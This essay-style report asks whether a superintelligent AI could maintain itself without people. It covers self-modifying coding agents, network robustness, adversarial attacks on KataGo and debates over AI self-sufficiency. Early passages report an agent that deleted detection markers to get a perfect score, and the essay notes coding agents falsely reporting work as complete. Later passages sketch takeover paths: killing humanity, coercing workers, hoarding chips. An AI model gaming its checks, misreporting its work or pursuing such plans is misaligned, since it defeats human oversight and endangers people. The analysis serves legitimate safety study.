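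The researchers then asked the system to cure this habit. Their program put special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers also appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool without using it. They scored each agent out of 2 for avoiding this. During 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the detector found nothing wrong.

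The removal of the markers shows how a self-modifying program can disable a checker. This is worse than the random damage in the earlier calculation, because random changes seldom break a checker, while a system that selects for high scores will favour changes that do. The agent that cheated had the higher score, so it was more likely to become a parent. Yudkowsky warned in 2008 that evolved code usually does what people ask under the conditions they tested, but "may also do something else on the side".

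Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they found that agents cheated more often when the code was visible. They noticed the missing markers because the system keeps a record of every change. Another AI system might also have spotted them in that record, but judged by its score alone, the agent would have looked like a complete success.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems have reached much higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7 percent for a system by Wang and colleagues and 78.3 percent for one by Liu and colleagues, both on the same 60 SWE-bench tasks. The systems used different language models, so some of the gain over the Darwin Gödel Machine probably comes from the models rather than from better self-modification.

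Wang and colleagues' system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, also chooses parents differently. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine measures how well an agent's whole line of descendants performs, because a high-scoring agent doesn't necessarily produce good offspring. This might also help with hidden faults, since an agent that passed today's tests but made later changes harder would lose its advantage once its descendants did badly. But it wouldn't catch an agent whose descendants all benefited from the same disabled detector. A hidden evaluation is more useful for that, and the system AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the rewrite passes one.

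In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not edit the procedure that determined what they should improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, the hyperagent, which combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes in a single program that can edit both. The hyperagent's gains on Polyglot were comparable to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, even though nobody had designed it specifically for programming. It also improved at reviewing scientific papers and designing rewards for training robots.

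While modifying themselves, hyperagents added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. These improvements carried over to new work. Hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics were still good at producing agents to mark Olympiad-level mathematics, and nearly all of this benefit came from the part that makes the changes. So a program can rewrite its own repairer many times and end up with a better one, at least when there is a reliable measure of the results.

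In these experiments, the program could not change how it was measured. The tests and the language models were fixed, and so was the method of choosing parents in the main experiments. The researchers say they have not shown unlimited or self-accelerating improvement.

Some researchers have begun to let the measure change too. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) cites the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system in which agents and their evaluators evolve together. This could stop agents from exploiting a fixed weakness. But it brings back the risk that a damaged evaluator will approve its own successors, unless something the system can't edit, such as a hidden set of tests, also checks the evaluators.

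## How far a superintelligent program would share these weaknesses and depend on people

The fifth premise of the maintenance argument is that a superintelligent program would be the same kind of software as an operating system or a telephone switch. The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, which Kurzweil expected to grow more complex without becoming as brittle as ordinary code. A network's weights come from training, so when the network gives a wrong answer, a maintainer usually has no single line of code to correct.

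### How networks respond to damage

Deleting 3 percent of an ordinary program's lines at random would probably stop it from running, but language models often survive damage on that scale. Most are *transformers*, networks of many layers, each of which adds its result to a running total from the layers before it. Removing a layer takes away only that layer's contribution, so the later layers still receive roughly what they received during training.

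*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other barely worsened a model's predictions. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their accuracy without retraining. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformer Layers as Painters* that the layers can even run in a different order or all at once on some kinds of problem.

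The losses do add up as a model loses more layers. In *No Free Swap* (2026), a model with eight billion weights kept 91.7 percent of its accuracy after losing one layer and 80.7 percent after losing five. On a task that required the exact last word of a passage, it kept only 74.9 percent after losing one layer. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) describes a steeper decline in a smaller model, which solved 80 percent of one set of problems when intact, 74 percent without one of its layers, and 26 or 6 percent without two, depending on which two.

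Lanier's remark that software breaks before it bends therefore poorly describes what happens when a network loses a layer. But much smaller changes can destroy a network. Computers store each weight as a string of bits, and some bits affect its value far more than others. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the most important bit of its exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A number that large can overwhelm everything else the network computes.

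Random damage seldom hits such a bit. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes 500 trials that each flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small language model at random. Most trials left its predictions close to normal, but 26 made them collapse. In some of those 26, one of the flipped bits alone was enough to cause the collapse.

Larger networks withstand widespread damage better. After 5,000 bit flips, a model with 1.5 billion weights had an accuracy of 4.8 percent and one with 70 billion had 58.4 percent, according to *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025). Size helps much less against an attacker who looks for the worst bit. *SBFA* (2025) reports that flipping a single bit can cripple large models as well as small ones, and finds no reliable link between a model's size and its number of critical bits.

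A maintainer also cannot find the critical weights just by looking for large ones. Earlier researchers had identified a few "super weights" that a model cannot do without. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that setting these to zero ruins two OLMo models, but setting the largest weights to zero did not harm Google's Gemma-2-9B-it.

### Repairing a network

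Accidental damage to weights is nevertheless one of the easier faults for a machine to repair. A program can detect the damage and reload a good copy without understanding what any weight does. It detects the damage by checking the weights against a stored checksum, a short number computed from the original file.

Some models can locate damage without a good copy to compare against. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), researchers corrupted one table of weights in a copy of a model with 27 billion weights and told the original only that some values were wrong. The original calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight in each table. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and at most 162 in any other, and the model identified the damaged table and repaired it. Two smaller models from the same family failed. This was an easy case, because the damage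 stood out and the model making the diagnosis was undamaged, but it shows that a program could find a fault in its own weights.

A flaw that the network learned in training is harder to repair. The weights are exactly as training left them, so the checksum matches, every backup has the same flaw and no value looks out of place. Developers usually respond with more training, which can spoil something else. *Scalpel and Brush* describes a bad repair, though the fault there was a missing layer. An AI agent adjusted 88,064 weights to bring the model's answers closer to reference answers. On one kind of problem, the wording became much more like the reference, but the share of correct answers fell from 98 to 60 percent. On another kind, it fell from 70 percent to zero. After a later attempt with different weights, the model got 100 percent right on the first kind and 76 percent on the second.

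The network is also only part of the program. KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than people, combines a neural network with ordinary code that runs on ordinary graphics chips. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) lists fixes for a crash, an endless recursion and code that wrote data outside its allotted memory. Older entries on the same page describe a June 2025 release that rescaled the network's weights to prevent crashes. A fault in that release's weight calculations completely broke one way of running KataGo on Apple computers, and the developer issued another release the next day. So the premise is right about the software around a network, whether or not it is right about the network itself.

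### Winning at Go without being robust

KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any person, can be used to test whether such a program still has weaknesses that an amateur could exploit. It is a good test because Go has exact rules, and players train against opponents who try to beat them. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to pick out promising moves and searches through positions that might follow.

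In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. This attacker was trained with 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo, and it won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing early and trained a new attacker.

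The new attacker exploited a different weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The attacker let KataGo form a ring around some of the attacker's stones, then captured the whole ring before KataGo protected it. This *cyclic attack* won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move.

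The attacker was weak enough for amateurs to beat. It beat KataGo, which beats professionals, only because it had specialised in exploiting one of KataGo's mistakes. Human experts also learned to beat KataGo with the cyclic attack, without a computer's help.

#### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer added hand-written cyclic positions to its training, and the program stopped losing to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers. The other defences were a cycle of attack and defence repeated nine times, and a new Go program that used a transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of network.

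| Program under attack | Positions it examined per move | Games won by a new cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more defensive training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program against another attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and so did having KataGo search more positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the attacker in the top row won only 27 percent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The attacker that won 81 percent of games against the nine-round version won only 4 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions. But no defence stopped every new attacker, and several attackers needed only a small fraction of the training their opponent had received.

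Another attacker won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which examined 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones. The attack exploited a rule against repeating an earlier board position. KataGo's developer explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that this rule almost never affects the best move, so the network had probably learned to ignore it.

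He gave a similar reason for the cyclic weakness. Rings are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it gets little practice with them. They also vary in size, in how firmly the stones connect and in what is happening inside them. Ten such differences with two options each would give 1,024 kinds of ring. An attacker probably finds one or two that work and looks no further, so fixing those leaves many others. The weakness resembles the long-lived faults in Linux that appear only under unusual conditions, except that nobody can go through a network's weights and correct the rule for rings.

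*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same difficulty in a network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut an attacker's success rate from 91.2 to 16.2 percent, but the attacker then learned to exploit a different weak point.

#### Newer results

Tseng and colleagues suspected that self-play was the cause, and suggested training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that two methods of this kind made agents for a fighting game harder to exploit, but a specially trained opponent still beat all of them more than half the time. People could also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and then kicking low at the right moment. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) describes agents for a card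 game that were closely matched when they played each other, but whose results differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them. Each agent was trained only once, so the gap may be partly luck.

In July 2026, the world's top Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points in each game. *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* quotes him as saying that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes his play in the deciding game as calm and focused on territory, so he seems to have won it by playing good Go rather than by setting a cyclic trap. Some analysts had thought a person might need six stones, so the match suggests that KataGo's lead over people is smaller than those analysts believed. It provides little evidence on whether KataGo still has the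 cyclic weakness.

A superintelligent program might handle such weaknesses better than KataGo does. A person can explain the cyclic attack to a beginner in a few sentences, but KataGo can't read the explanation. A program that is better than people at nearly all intellectual work could presumably read it, remember a defeat and change its play in the next game. Still, the experiments show that a program can perform at a superhuman level and have easily exploited flaws. Most maintenance involves no opponent searching for these flaws, but a program that runs for decades will meet many situations that were rare in its training, and those could expose them too.

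### Copies that share a flaw

Software is easy to copy, so a superintelligent program could run on a million machines and assign some copies to maintain the rest. This would protect it well against broken machines, but much less against a learned flaw, because every copy would have it. The Boeing 787's four control units similarly all had the same flaw.

Separately built systems can share flaws too. The cyclic attack works against at least six Go programs from different teams, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program lost 2.5 percent of its games against the original attacker, which had never trained against it. A model built on top of another can also inherit its weak points. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) identified bits that harm language models when flipped, then flipped the same bits in image-reading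 models built on them. These models lost at least half of their accuracy.

Suppose instead that the million copies came from ten systems with different designs and training. A flaw in one system might stop 100,000 copies, but the other 900,000 could diagnose and repair it. This protection costs more because somebody has to train and maintain ten systems instead of one. The Go results also suggest that the systems must differ in how they learn as well as in their design. A program trying to preserve its goals might also hesitate to let differently trained systems change its weights, because they might not share those goals.

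### Power, chips and spare parts

Even a flawless network would need electricity and working chips. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, argues that an AI which suddenly killed everyone in a world like today's would doom itself:

1. Data centres depend on an electricity grid, and people run its power plants and replace the parts that break.
2. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years.
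3. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few key companies at each step.
4. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the minds of engineers, who pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

The AI could wait until robots can do this work. AI Impacts replies that it would have to test whether it could run the whole supply chain, and that people would notice an AI practising chip-making or running its own power grid much more easily than a hidden intention. But companies already want to automate factories and power plants to save money. An AI that helped them would look like a successful product, and people might build everything it needed without being deceived about what the machines could do.

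An AI could also try to survive on a small base, such as a building with solar panels, a few robots and access to abandoned data centres. If it needed 1,000 chips and each lasted six years, it would use about 167 a year, so 100,000 spares would last 600 years. It could spend that time learning to make simpler chips than today's, even by methods too slow for any company to use. This calculation assumes that 1,000 chips are enough, that spares don't deteriorate in storage and that the robots can maintain themselves and the solar panels. The last assumption is the most doubtful, since today's robots depend on factories for parts. An AI that needed a large data centre on the public grid would stop running soon after the grid failed.

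AI Impacts also considers whether an AI might force or persuade the people it needs to cooperate, but thinks the AI would have trouble doing this with everyone in such a widely spread supply chain. One reader objected that the argument overstates the obstacles because it was made without trying to solve them as the AI would. That seems fair, but the argument still shows that an AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason to keep people alive until it had a tested replacement for them.

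### When could AI do without people?

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone for this. A *self-sufficient* AI population could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without people. It would have to mine materials, make chips, keep power plants running and repair its own robots, all with no human labour or advice. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She debated the milestone with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Their forecasts in Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, are far apart:

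| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of self-sufficient AI | More than 50% within 10 years | Less than 10% within 20 years |
| Longer-term view | Could come much sooner | Median of 50 years, with a 10–20% chance of never |

#### Robots and repairs

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software isn't good enough, as was long true of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make many existing robots useful fairly quickly. Lee thinks robots' bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

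He put particular stress on repairs. A robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out is not worth buying. For an AI's survival, profit matters less than whether robots can repair each other faster than they break. Suppose a robot works for seven days between breakdowns and each repair takes one day of another robot's work, including making the parts. Repairs then take up a seventh of all the robots' work. If each repair takes seven days, the robots have no time for anything else. Robots that break often can therefore still keep each other running if repairs take little work, but nobody knows how much work a repair would take if robots also had to make every part.

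Lee also expects practical problems to slow the spread of robots. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere, but they weren't. Waymo has working self-driving cars and still needs years to build enough of them. Even once a robot with human abilities exists, he would allow 10 to 20 years to build the hundred million or billion he thinks are necessary. These examples are good evidence about businesses that need profits and regulators' permission. They would be less relevant if AI made robots so valuable that companies rushed to build them, which is roughly what Cotra expects.

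#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things such as which settings prevent a problem on a particular machine. An AI could be far more intelligent than these workers and still lack this knowledge, much as Oxide's engineers could not have known about the second reset until they tried it.

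Cotra answered that automating this work would be profitable, so companies would train AI systems to do it while the workers were still there to learn from. She added that more capable AI might also recover the knowledge by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. Her first argument seems stronger for chip factories, where demand is enormous, than for their many small suppliers. For the suppliers, she relies on general-purpose robots that can learn almost any task.

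#### How many people would it still need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants researchers to track how this number falls, because full self-sufficiency is a late milestone and earlier ones may matter more. For example, an AI that knew how to do everything but lacked hands might direct people through earpieces while watching through cameras on their heads.

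Lee agrees that this might become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people, but he thinks it would take many more than a few thousand workers. A machine may do 99 percent of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody must be there to do the rest. Cotra worries that once an AI needs only hundreds or thousands of people, it could find enough who were willing or whom it could coerce. The AI would then still depend on people, but most of humanity could no longer stop it by refusing to help.

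Neither of them treats the need for people as necessarily permanent. Lee gives at most a 20 percent chance that it will never end, and he bases this on the possibility that machines can't match some abilities of living bodies, not on anything about software.

### Could an unreliable system still be dangerous?

A superintelligent system could cause harm that continues after it breaks down, so the failings of computers, which Lanier called our species' best insurance, might not protect us. Suppose such a system works perfectly for one month and then stops for good. Within that month it could steal money, publish secrets, damage a power grid or help somebody make a dangerous virus. If a new disease has infected 100 people by the day the system fails, and cases double every four days, there will be more than three million cases two months later.

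Other harms would require the system to last. A system that couldn't maintain itself couldn't rule a country for decades or run mines and factories after everyone was dead. The maintenance argument is much stronger against these outcomes than against a catastrophe.

Real systems don't fail on schedule. If a system has the same chance of failing every day and lasts 30 days on average, the chance that it lasts long enough to finish a plan depends on how long the plan takes:

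| Length of the plan | Chance that the system lasts long enough |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 97% |
| 1 week | 79% |
| 30 days | 37% |
| 6 months | 0.2% |
| 1 year | About 1 in 190,000 |

Unreliability is therefore strong protection against long plans if nobody restarts the system, but owners usually restart useful software when it fails. A system that saves its progress can then continue where it stopped, and a plan that takes a year might need only about a dozen restarts. People who don't know about the plan would have no reason to refuse to restart the system.

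An unreliable system can also cause harm without aiming to. If hospitals and power companies come to depend on a system that fails after a month, its failure could hurt many people.

The argument that killing everyone would be suicide depends on the AI understanding its own situation. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might not care about its survival, and compares this to murder-suicide. An AI could also care about surviving but be mistaken about what it needs. AI programming agents often report that their work is complete when it isn't, and the Go program KataGo misjudges rings of stones that a beginner could learn to protect. An AI with a similar blind spot about power plants might believe it no longer needed people, and discover its mistake only after killing them.
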